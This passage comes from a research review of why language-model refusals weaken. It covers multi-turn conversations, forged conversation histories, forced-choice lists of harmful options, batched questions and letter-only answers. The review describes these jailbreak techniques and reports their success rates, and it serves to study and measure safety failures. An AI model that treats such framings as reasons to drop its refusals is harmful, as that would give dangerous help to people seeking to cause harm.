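Each model answered the final request once per condition, so extra attempts at that request can't explain the differences. Length probably doesn't explain a 32-point rise either, since five short turns add much less text than most padding experiments do. But Kumarappan and Mujoo didn't test a harmless history of equal length, or put the whole conversation into one message. The subject of the history, the model's own answers and the division into turns could each have contributed.

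### Changing the history around a fixed request

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, kept the final request fixed and altered the history before it. The table compares what they found with what dilution alone would predict:

| Change to the history | Effect on compliance | Prediction from dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Put the earlier turns in a different order | Large fall | No change |
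| Shorten each earlier turn | Fall | Fall |
| Keep the last two turns instead of only the last one | Lower with two | Higher with two |
| Insert a refusal | Fall | Slight rise |

Only the result for shortened turns fits dilution, and it could also be explained by the content lost in shortening. Reordering the turns kept their content and length but still reduced compliance, so their sequence must matter. Inserting a refusal reduced compliance even though it made the context longer. The reduction was largest when the refusal came late in the conversation or replaced the opening turn.

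The reordering result is somewhat ambiguous, since shuffling may also lower compliance by making it unclear what the final request refers to. Shuffling a harmless conversation in the same way would show how much of the drop in compliance comes from this confusion.

Li and colleagues also chose which past responses the model could see. In an ordinary conversation, any refusals would remain in the context and could make later refusals more likely. The tests show that history can cause compliance, but not how often ordinary conversations produce such a history.

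They then measured the refusal component in the final layer of Llama-3-8B. It was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the conversation, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the total fall came at the first turn. Slow dilution would spread the fall across the conversation, so these figures fit an abrupt shift better.

Accumulated history can't explain most of that shift, because it occurs at the first turn, before any earlier exchanges exist. The wording and framing of the opening message are more likely causes. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the model building on its own compliant answers, but this could explain only the small changes after the first turn. If later turns strongly affect behaviour, they may act through something other than this measure of refusal, or small changes may matter once the refusal component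 is already near zero.

The shift also differs from the "refusal cliff" that Yin and colleagues found at the end of a reasoning trace. Llama-3-8B writes no reasoning trace, and its refusal component fell at the start of the conversation. Both changes are abrupt, but they may have different causes.

### Safety over 51 replies

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied much longer conversations. They tested three open models on one request for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. In each test, a second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the original aim, and a classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

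They measure depth by counting messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the tested model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe:

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
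| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety began to fall around the second reply, and most of the decline came by depth 11. For the deeper test, Salmani and Lewis sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request, so chance is unlikely to explain such large drops. But they tested only two requests, which is too few to tell how common the decline is.

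Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that their results don't show that length alone caused the decline in safety. The main missing control is a harmless conversation of equal length that ends with the same harmful request. If safety fell just as much after the harmless conversation, length would be the likely cause. If safety stayed high, the cause would have to be something about the adversarial history, such as repeated pressure or the model's own unsafe answers.

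They do offer some evidence that the tested model's replies depend on more than the latest message. As the conversation continued, the classifier generally labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe, while the model's replies became less safe. But a message such as "Can you give more detail?" can look harmless by itself and still continue a harmful request.

The results also rely on one classifier, Llama Guard 4. Chen and colleagues found that guard models miss more unsafe content as the surrounding text grows. If the classifier reads the whole conversation, the same weakness could make late replies look safer than they are. Salmani and Lewis also raise the possibility that an adversarial conversation could affect how a classifier scores the replies in it. The classifier might then label a harmless reply unsafe. Human ratings of a sample of replies from each depth would show which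 error is larger.

### Many turns also mean many attempts

A sceptic could argue that conversations succeed mainly because the user can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt to get a harmful answer has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. A model could therefore look far less safe in conversation than on single requests even if earlier turns had no influence on it.

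Repeated attempts make at least one unsafe reply more likely, but they can't fully explain the results from Salmani and Lewis, who report the share of safe replies at each depth. That share would stay level if every attempt had the same chance of a safe reply, but it fell. The simulated user might have become more persuasive over time, though, so the fall doesn't prove that the history itself made the model less safe.

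Many studies instead count a conversation as a success if any turn succeeds. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports how this success rate grew from turn to turn across 540 conversations in which one model tried to get another to write a persuasive essay against a scientific consensus. The second model had written one in 6% of conversations by the end of the first turn, 22% by the second and 26% by the third. The last two turns added only about two points.

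If every turn had a 6% chance of success, the total success rate would be about 12% after two turns, 17% after three and 27% after five. The observed rate after five turns is close to that prediction, but it rose more than predicted at the second turn, so the second message seems to have done more than repeat the first. However, the persuading model did not always ask for the essay in its first message, so some conversations may have effectively begun a turn later. The small gain at the end suggests that some refusals were stable and that further attempts would have achieved little.

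Li and colleagues made the closest comparison with repeated single attempts. They tested Llama-3-8B on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, and counted a failure if the model fully complied at any point in the conversation. The failure rate was 94.0%. When they removed the history and sent the messages separately, it fell by 25.5 points, to about 68.5%. That drop is well outside sampling error, so the history made a difference.

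But nearly three quarters of the failures remained without any history. A 15% chance of failure on each of seven independent attempts would produce an overall rate of about 68%, and the procedure allowed seven turns plus some retries. The separate messages also differed from the original request, so their wording could account for some of the remaining failures.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the number of attempts more directly. They ran five multi-turn attack methods on 159 HarmBench requests with four models, under two budgets. The larger budget allowed up to 50 messages to the model for each request. The smaller one allowed at most 10, with no fresh starts and a limit on retries.

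Averaged over all 20 combinations of method and model, the smaller budget cut the ASR by about 15 points. Three methods lost between 12 and 36 points on every model, while another barely changed. On GPT-5, one method's ASR fell from 81.1% to 45.9%. Much of some methods' apparent strength therefore came from the amount of searching they were allowed to do. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that methods trained on a few thousand queries exposed failures that fixed test conversations mostly missed.

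The choice of judge mattered even more. When Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed, the average ASR was about 32 points lower than with each method's own judge. In one case on GPT-5, it fell from 71.1% to 12.0%. Requiring agreement can only lower the score, but drops this large mean that published figures for multi-turn attacks are often not comparable.

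Repeated attempts and lenient judging don't explain everything. With the smaller budget and all three judges, the best result was still 67.3% on GPT-4o and 25.2% on GPT-5. But Zhang and colleagues used conversations under both budgets, so they don't show how well the same number of unconnected messages would have worked.

*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-prompt attacks with conversations, allowing one attempt each. The conversations succeeded more often, and their success rate increased with the number of turns. This is evidence that repeated attempts don't fully explain the difference, but it isn't decisive. One conversation still contains several messages, and the single prompts were generated by a separate attack method, so the two approaches differed in more than conversation history.

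Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparison best avoids the problem of repeated attempts because it scores the same final request with and without history. Its results suggest that history by itself can have a large effect on some models and almost none on others. Testing the same text as a conversation and as a single message would show whether the division into turns also matters.

### When a model can't trust its history

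A conversation history may also be false. Software must resend the whole conversation to the model each time the user writes, and many providers leave this to the client, the program on the user's side. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, published in March 2025, points out that a system that accepts history from the client can't verify that the model wrote the answers attributed to it. A false record of past compliance could then influence the next reply in the same way as a real one.

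Microsoft reported that this weakness affected most of the leading models it tested. It counted a task as a success if any of up to five attempts worked, so repetition may also have contributed to the result. Services that keep the conversation on their own servers, as ChatGPT and Copilot did, were not exposed to this form of manipulation.

A provider can prevent forgery by keeping its own copy of the conversation history. It can also attach a cryptographic signature, a code made with a secret key, and check that it still matches the history when the history comes back. These measures don't protect open models that users run themselves, because the users control the whole input. They also don't help when a genuine history makes the model less likely to refuse.

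Models sometimes detect false histories without such checks, but not reliably. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) altered models' past output to include text that contradicted their usual answers to harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never disowned its own text. When the insertion was a complete earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the turn as foreign.

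Researchers studying conversation history often write or edit a model's past answers to control what it reads, as Armstrong and Li and colleagues did. If a model partly discounts answers that don't look like its own, these experiments could underestimate how strongly it follows the answers it really gave.

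## Why does a list of harmful options weaken refusal?

The leading explanation is that the model compares the options instead of considering whether to answer. Several controlled tests fit this explanation, though none proves it. Part of the measured effect may come from scoring, since a model that endorses an option is agreeing with something the asker wrote.

Models comply more often when they are given a list of options that are all harmful. Context dilution can't explain this, because the list adds harmful text rather than benign text, so the harmful share of the context doesn't shrink.

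### The same questions in seven formats

The main evidence comes from *When Choices Become Risks*, by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested guard models). Annotators wrote 300 questions in Chinese about how to do something harmful, each with four plausible answers, all harmful. The questions are divided equally among public disorder, deception of institutions, violence, property crime and fraud, and invasion of privacy. Native speakers checked an English translation.

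Chen and colleagues put every question to 14 models in seven formats. They ran Qwen3-8B both with and without thinking, which makes 15 settings. The first format is the open question, and later formats gradually add options, a request to choose and a request to explain. The last two formats also require practical detail. GPT-4o judged each response three times under differently worded instructions, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

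They report two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) counts responses that give harmful help or endorse a harmful option. Severe ASR is meant to count only responses with substantive harmful content. The table gives averages over the 15 settings, based on the counts in the paper for each type of harm:

| Format | ASR, Chinese | Severe ASR, Chinese | ASR, English | Severe ASR, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
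| Open question | 5.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Options added | 9.2% | 8.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Labelled as multiple-choice | 23.8% | 20.7% | 31.4% | 23.7% |
| Choice requested | 39.1% | 35.4% | 42.7% | 33.4% |
| Choice and explanation requested | 56.3% | 53.4% | 55.9% | 51.7% |
| Practical detail also requested | 35.0% | 33.4% | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| Further detail requested | 32.6% | 31.6% | 46.8% | 44.1% |

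Both rates peaked when the prompt asked for a choice and an explanation. This was true in both languages and for all five types of harm, but the averages hide large differences between models. These are the ASRs for some of them on the Chinese questions:

| Model | Open question | Choice and explanation | Practical detail also requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
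| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 39.0% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.7% | 65.7% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 72.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 78.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 94.0% | 87.7% |

GPT-5's increase is four questions out of 300, which could be chance, but the other models' increases are too large to be chance. Forced choice therefore doesn't weaken refusal in every model, and a low ASR on open questions doesn't predict which models it will affect. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored zero on open questions but differed by 67 points under forced choice.

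### From "should I answer?" to "which option fits?"

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between following instructions and avoiding harm. A model that refuses a forced-choice question fails to do the task as stated, so training to follow instructions pushes it to compare the options. It may do this without ever evaluating whether to do the task at all.

On this account, compliance should rise as the pressure to choose increases, and it did. Adding options without asking for a choice raised the average ASR by only 4 points in Chinese and about 6 in English. Most of the increase came after the prompt presented the question as multiple-choice and asked the model to pick. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports a similar pattern on questions about hazardous knowledge, where much refusal remained with options alone and most of it disappeared once the prompt required a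 letter-only answer.

The partial recovery is harder to explain. The last two formats ask the model to do more, so pressure to complete the task should be at least as strong, yet the average ASR on the Chinese questions fell by 21 points when the prompt first asked for practical detail. One untested possibility is that a request for a procedure looks more like the open how-to requests in safety training, which would make the harm easier to recognize.

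The recovery was also uneven. On translations of the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR fell from 78.0% to 6.0% in Chinese but only from 70.0% to 49.7% in English. DeepSeek-V3.2's English ASR stayed above 93% in all of the last three formats. GPT-5 mini's ASR was highest in both languages when the prompt first asked for practical detail. Any general explanation has to account for models responding to the same demand in opposite ways.

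Other research supports the broader idea that a model's safety depends on its task. *SDGO* (2025) tested models on 500 harmful requests disguised with a known jailbreak method. Qwen2.5-72B identified every request as harmful when asked to judge it, but resisted only 21% of them when asked to respond. *SG-Bench* (2024) found the opposite pattern, with models less safe when they had to judge or choose than when they wrote open-ended answers. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different prompts.

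A 2025 study by Góral and colleagues suggests that the options also have to be useful. According to Chen and colleagues, a small part of that study used options that were harmful but didn't achieve the stated aim, and models tended to refuse. However, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* notes that when all the options on ordinary reasoning questions were wrong, models with alignment training usually still picked one. Models may therefore generally tend to choose from any list they get, unless the options are harmful and none fits the question.

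### What the controls show

Chen and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time for GPT-4o, using the Chinese questions. The table combines these controls with results from the main experiment:

| What the prompt contained | ASR for GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Open question | 1.0% |
| Options, with no request to choose | 1.3% |
| Request for an answer and explanation, with no options | 8.7% |
| Options and a request for the choice only | 30.0% |
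| Options and a request for a choice and explanation | 31.0% |

Listing options alone had almost no effect, and asking for an explained answer without options had a modest effect. The large increase came when the prompt listed options and asked the model to choose between them. This fits the task-completion explanation well.

But removing the options also removes the demand to choose, so the drop from 31.0% to 8.7% could come from the loss of the harmful text, the loss of the demand, or both. The low rate for the prompt with options but no demand suggests that both are necessary for GPT-4o, though that prompt also lacked the multiple-choice label and the request to explain.

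The 30.0% and 31.0% rates differ by three questions, so the request for an explanation seems to matter little. But the result is odd because the paper's definition of ASR isn't supposed to count a bare option letter as a success, and this control asked only for the chosen option. Either GPT-4o wrote more than it was asked for, or the judge counted some simple selections as successes. The instructions for the human annotators who checked the judge do count selecting a harmful option as a success. The paper gives no severe ASR for this control, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o would have provided substantive harmful content without being asked to explain.

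Another control kept the harmful question and replaced all four options with plausible benign ones. The table gives severe ASR for the format that asks for a choice and an explanation:

| Model | Harmful options, English | Benign options, English | Harmful options, Chinese | Benign options, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 0.3% | 71.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 0.3% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
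| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 1.3% | 65.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 2.0% | 53.3% | 0.3% |

The figures for harmful options are about 3 to 12 points lower than in the main experiment, so these measurements vary somewhat between runs. That variation is much smaller than the effect of the benign options.

In the control, where the options were benign, the models still chose one in most cases, so a multiple-choice task by itself doesn't make them write harmful material. This gives only limited support to the proposed mechanism, because a model that picks a benign option and explains it has completed the task safely, whether or not it considered refusing. The control shows that the harm in the answers depends on the harm in the options, but not whether the model failed to judge the request.

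Chen and colleagues also checked whether models were choosing by position. Across all settings, each of the four letters received between 18% and 30% of the choices, so no letter dominated. When they shuffled the options for GPT-4o, it chose the same option in 66.7% of the questions where it complied both times, compared with 25% expected by chance. GPT-4o was therefore responding mainly to the content of the options, as the explanation requires, but changing their order changed its choice in a third of these cases.

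If a model complies without checking whether it should answer, thinking first might help by giving it a chance to check. The evidence from Qwen3-8B is mixed. When the prompt asked for a choice and an explanation in Chinese, thinking cut ASR from 96.0% to 86.7%. When the English prompt only added options, thinking raised ASR from 23.0% to 55.7%. The model may have used its reasoning to work out the best option, but the study didn't examine the traces.

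Giving the model a way to decline within the format tests the explanation more directly. When Chen and colleagues added a refusal option, the attack success rate fell sharply on most of the models they tested, but hardly at all on Llama-3.1-8B. The lack of an option to decline therefore can't be the main reason Llama-3.1-8B complies.

### Higher rates on questions written by models

Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 write 300 Chinese questions each, with harmful options. Models failed on these much more often. The table shows ASR for the two models that did best on the human-written questions:

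| Model and format | Human-written | Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Written by Qwen3-Max | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, open question | 0.0% | 7.7% | 19.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, options added | 1.0% | 40.0% | 72.3% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, choice and explanation | 5.7% | 56.3% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5, open question | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5, options added | 0.3% | 4.3% | 16.7% | 59.7% |
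| GPT-5, choice and explanation | 1.7% | 10.0% | 49.3% | 82.7% |

The recovery also mostly disappeared. GPT-5, for instance, still had an ASR of 80.3% in the most demanding format on questions it had written itself. Familiarity with its own style can't fully explain the high rates, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote none of the questions and did even worse.

Options had little effect on the human-written questions until the prompt asked for a choice, but on the questions written by GPT-5, adding options alone raised the average ASR across all settings from 17% to about 90%. The models may have taken a list of options as an implied request to choose, but then it is unclear why they rarely did so with the human-written lists.

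A simpler explanation is that the model-written material was less plainly harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write questions closer to the boundary of what is acceptable, and that differences in wording may contribute. A low attack success rate on the open-ended versions doesn't rule this out, because a model can give a safe, general answer to a borderline question, which counts as neither a refusal nor a successful attack. When options are listed, endorsing any of them can count as a success.

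Test sets can contain questions that aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the prompts from a large jailbreak study, including ten on political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. It would help to review the model-written questions in the same way and to report a severe ASR for them, which the paper does only for human-written questions. Until then, the rates near 100% on model-written questions are weaker evidence of danger than the lower rates on human-written ones.

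### Does endorsing a supplied option count as harmful help?

An open question requires the model to supply the answer, whereas the asker has already written four possible answers in these forced-choice questions. A model that endorses one may therefore add very little information. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits, the equivalent of two yes/no answers.

A reliable recommendation can still help a person who doesn't know which of four plans would work. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether the models chose the most effective option, and GPT-4o's recommendation changed with the order of the options in a third of the cases where it complied twice. Advice that depends on the order of a list is less useful to someone planning harm, but giving it is still a failure to refuse.

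The ASR therefore measures different things in different formats. For open questions, it is roughly the share of responses in which the model provides harmful help. When the prompt lists options, it also includes responses that select, rank or justify something the asker wrote. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

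Even with a consistent definition, a judge could make different errors in different formats. Chouldechova and colleagues show how this affects the expected result:

expected ASR = *t*·*α* + *f*·(1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true share of harmful responses, *t* is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags as harmful, and *f* is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose a model gives harmful help 5% of the time in both formats, and the judge flags 95% of those responses. If the judge also flags 2% of harmless open answers but 25% of harmless multiple-choice answers, the expected ASR is 6.7% for open answers and 28.5% for multiple choice. These numbers are invented, but they show how judge errors could produce a large apparent effect without any change in the model's behaviour.

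Chen and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 300 responses and found 96.0% agreement for ASR and 92.7% for severe ASR. Errors as large as those in the invented example are therefore unlikely, although they report agreement only for the whole sample, not for each format. The check also can't settle what the scores mean, because the annotators applied the same rule about endorsing options.

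The severe measure resolves part of the problem by excluding bare choices, repetition of the options, generic filler and responses that mainly warn the user. Severe ASR still rose from 4.7% to 53.4% on the Chinese questions, and about 95% of the successes at the peak also counted as severe. In most successful responses, then, the models had written something in support of a harmful option.

The paper describes severe responses as containing steps, concrete procedures or information that makes the harm substantially easier, but the judge was also told to accept a logical reason for choosing the harmful option. Some responses rated severe may therefore only have explained why one of the asker's ideas was better than the others, without adding any practical detail.

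The severe measure counts the reasons a model gives, which matters most for the format with the highest rates because its prompt includes an explicit request for an explanation. When that request first appeared in the English prompt, Mistral-7B's ASR rose by 9 points, from 79.3% to 88.7%, while its severe ASR rose by 40, from 36.3% to 76.0%. Most of the extra severe responses probably came from questions the model was already complying with.

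It is fairer to compare the open questions with the forced-choice format that first asks for practical detail, since both ask how to do something. Severe ASR was 4.7% for the open format and 33.4% for the forced-choice format in Chinese, and 5.0% and 47.6% in English. The looser rule could inflate the forced-choice figures, but the gap suggests that forced choice often leads models to provide harmful content beyond a simple endorsement.

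A better measure would count only harmful information that is not already in the prompt. Judges could compare each response with the options and score what the model added, and experts could check whether the addition was correct. This would hold open and forced-choice responses to the same standard. Current results show that many models refuse less under forced choice, but not how much more they help someone who wants to cause harm.

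### One harmful item among harmless ones

When only one option in a list is harmful, the model can complete the task safely by choosing another, so the task-completion explanation predicts less harm than when every option is harmful. Context dilution, though, predicts that the benign options could make the harmful one less noticeable. Chen and colleagues tested only lists of four harmful options or four benign ones, and left options of varying harmfulness to future work. No published experiment seems to have varied the share of harmful options in a list.

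There is published work on a related case, in which a prompt contains several separate questions and the model is supposed to answer all of them. Several attacks place a harmful request among harmless ones in this way, and some models then answer requests that they refuse when asked alone. One controlled study, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, varies the harmful share. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who studied many-shot attacks.)

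They kept the number of questions at 12 and changed how many were harmful:

| Harmful questions out of 12 | Share of questions | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 55% | 52% |
| 2 | 17% | 45% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 32% | 0% |

Both models became safer as the share of harmful questions grew, which context dilution predicts, and the change on GPT-5.3 was very large. But a prompt with three harmful questions also gives the model three chances to detect harm, so the number of harmful questions could matter more than their share. The earlier tests of guard models had the same ambiguity.

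Two other comparisons suggest that the harmful question's share of the prompt isn't the main cause. Kim and colleagues increased the total from 12 questions to 90, which cut the share of a single harmful question from 8% to about 1%, but ASR didn't rise on either of the two open models they tested. They also kept 12 questions and added unrelated text until the prompt for Qwen3-8B was more than four times as long, and ASR went from 82% to 79%. If dilution alone weakened refusal, ASR should have risen in both cases, and Llama-3.1-8B's ASR, at least, was low enough to rise substantially.

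The results fit better with an effect that comes from having several tasks to complete and levels off after a fairly small number of tasks. That would make these prompts more like forced choice than like long documents. In both multi-task and forced-choice prompts, the request is part of a larger task, and a model that refuses it has to leave that task unfinished or break its format.

The prompts also contained instructions that discouraged refusal, a possible confound. With these instructions, the attack success rate on four models was 1% to 3% when the harmful question appeared alone and 52% to 66% when harmless questions accompanied it. The instructions alone therefore don't explain the effect. The comparison didn't test a set of questions without the instructions, so they may still be necessary for it.

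Kim and colleagues also used two probes trained on single requests to examine Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations. At the end of the harmful question, one probe gave an average probability of 0.907 that the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, that average fell from 0.846 with two questions to 0.171 with ten. Their measure of the refusal signal also fell. The model seems to detect the harm when it processes the question, but carry less of that information forward to the start of its reply.

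This is close to the measurement still missing from experiments on long contexts, though these prompts were short, at about 900 tokens for 12 questions. The reading at the last token may also be low simply because that token comes after harmless questions, and a probe trained on single requests may respond mainly to the most recent one. Comparing refused and answered prompts with the same number of questions would show whether the reading predicts refusal.

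Kim and colleagues found that the harmful question received more attention in successful attacks than in failed ones, the opposite of what we would expect if dilution worked by drawing attention away from the question. However, they measured attention while the model was writing its response, when we would expect it to attend to the question it was answering. Measuring attention just before the response begins would be a better test.

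## What does requiring an answer letter do to refusal and to safety tests?

When a model may reply only with a letter, it almost never refuses, even on questions about hazardous knowledge that it usually won't answer in prose. The best evidence about what happens inside the model comes from two small models, and is consistent with the idea that choosing a letter early prevents refusal, but doesn't establish it. Many safety tests use multiple choice, so their scores may be a poor measure of whether a model would refuse.

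### Hazardous questions with and without options

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. (They are not the Li and colleagues who studied conversation history.) Experts wrote questions about knowledge close to dangerous work, such as its precursors or components, and removed the most sensitive ones. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, unlike the questions in which every option is harmful.

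The benchmark measures hazardous knowledge and checks whether "unlearning" methods remove it from a model. Its original scoring counts whichever letter from A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer. This always produces a letter, so it can't register a refusal.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of 3,668 WMDP questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with thinking off. For the open-ended version, the researchers removed the options and reworded 830 questions. They sampled ten answers per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for refusal phrases. For the multiple-choice version, they took the most likely next token from the model's whole vocabulary and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

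The paper's counts imply that Llama refused in about 10% of its open answers and Qwen in about 1%. When the models were given options and had to answer with a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open runs. In this format, Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it had never refused. Llama therefore had knowledge that it usually withheld in open answers but gave when a letter was required.

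Larger models rarely refuse WMDP questions either. In tests for the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and three other models refused none. Those tests had no open-ended version, so they don't show how many refusals the multiple-choice format removed.

The main comparison in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* changed both the instructions and the options. A follow-up separated their effects, using 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. When the prompt included the options but no instruction to give only a letter, the probability that Llama began with its usual refusal word was about 0.5. Describing the task as multiple choice without requiring a bare letter left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Requiring a bare letter cut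 it to about 0.05. Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results, and Qwen behaved the same way.

The main cause is therefore requiring a letter rather than listing the options. This agrees with the earlier GPT-4o result, in which harmful options had almost no effect until the prompt asked for a choice.

The first token is an imperfect measure of refusal, because a model could write a letter and then decline to say more. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examined the full text of six older models' responses to opinion questions. Stricter letter instructions generally lowered refusal in the full text too, so the effect isn't limited to the first token. The first token also often disagreed with the written answer, in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B. That model refused every question in one section of a general knowledge test, but first-token scoring did not show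 this.

### How an early choice could pre-empt refusal

The proposed explanation has four steps:

1. The instruction makes the four letters the only acceptable first tokens.
2. In its middle layers, the model matches the options to the question and settles on a letter.
3. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so a strong preference for a letter leaves little for the word that would begin a refusal.
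4. The model writes the letter and stops. A longer answer would give it more chances to recognize the harm, as Chua and colleagues observed in some jailbreaks.

To follow the second step, the researchers used a "tuned lens", a trained conversion that turns the activation at any layer into a prediction of the next token. The table shows the layers in which each kind of answer took shape:

| What the lens showed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
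|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely, multiple choice | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal word builds up, open-ended | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

In multiple-choice prompts, the probability of the refusal word stayed near zero at every layer. The rise in the correct letter's probability looked the same whether or not the model refused the open-ended version of the question.

The researchers also used cosine similarity to measure how closely activations aligned with the refusal direction, regardless of their size. In layer 11 of Llama, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that it usually refused, and 0.035 to 0.038 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. Qwen's values had the same order but were all near zero. Because Qwen had also refused only 67 of the questions, the researchers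 call its result suggestive.

### Does the evidence show pre-emption?

The timing in Llama counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Alignment with the refusal direction was already low at layer 11, but the letter didn't become likely until layers 15 to 18. Later layers can't affect earlier ones while the model computes a single next token, so the letter becoming likely can't have caused the low alignment at layer 11.

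The refusal word supports the same conclusion. It began to rise at about layer 11 in open prompts but never rose in multiple-choice prompts. If the letter had interrupted a refusal in progress, the refusal word should have started to rise, then fallen once the letter took over. The instruction may therefore weaken refusal before the model settles on an answer. But the lens can't rule out an earlier choice, because the model might have started choosing in a form that the lens couldn't convert into a letter.

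To test causation, the study disabled the ten attention heads that most directly raised the scores of the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. These ten heads therefore affect the balance between answering and refusing, but even with them disabled, the correct letter was still about 13 times as likely as the refusal word.

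Even this small rise may not mean that the refusal signal recovered. If *r* is the model's score for the refusal word and *a* is its score for the correct letter, then

P(refusal word) / P(correct letter) = e^(*r* − *a*)

Disabling the heads raised this ratio about eightfold. A fall of about 2.1 in *a* would produce that increase even if *r* stayed the same, and the researchers had picked these heads because they raise the letters' scores. Measuring *r* or the refusal component after disabling the heads would show whether refusal itself became stronger.

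The heads were also in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter became likely, so disabling them didn't test the effect of an early choice. The intervention didn't restore refusal in Qwen, or when the system prompt demanded a bare letter. The second failure is especially hard to reconcile with the explanation, because the same study identifies that demand as the trigger.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested one benchmark and two models of about 8 billion parameters, derived the refusal direction from a different set of prompts, and looked mainly at single layers near the end of the prompt.

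The study shows that instructing these models to answer with a letter makes them refuse less. Its internal measurements fit pre-emption, but they fit at least as well with the instruction changing how the model interprets the task, so that refusal never starts. A more decisive test would be to keep the instruction, stop the letter from forming in the middle layers, and check whether the refusal component rises in later layers.

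### Measured safety in two formats

Concern about multiple-choice safety scores predates this work on mechanisms. Wang, Teng and colleagues reported in *Fake Alignment* (2023) that common models averaged 94.94% on open-ended safety tests and 78.3% on multiple-choice ones. The two averages came from different existing tests, so the questions differed as well as the format.

The researchers then wrote matched questions and tested 14 models on them. They reported averages of about 95% for the open-ended versions and 51% for the multiple-choice versions. Some of this larger gap comes from stricter scoring, because a model passed a multiple-choice question only if it chose the safe option in every order they tried. A model that always picked the first option would therefore score zero.

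As a control, Wang and colleagues gave the same models science questions in both formats and found a gap of only about five points. This suggests that most of the models could handle multiple choice in general. But the researchers describe the strict rule only for the safety questions, so the control doesn't show how much of the safety gap that rule caused.

Gringras (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Five models answered 220 matched items in both formats, once directly and once through software that combined several answers. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's stated opinion, and BBQ tests for social bias.

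| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
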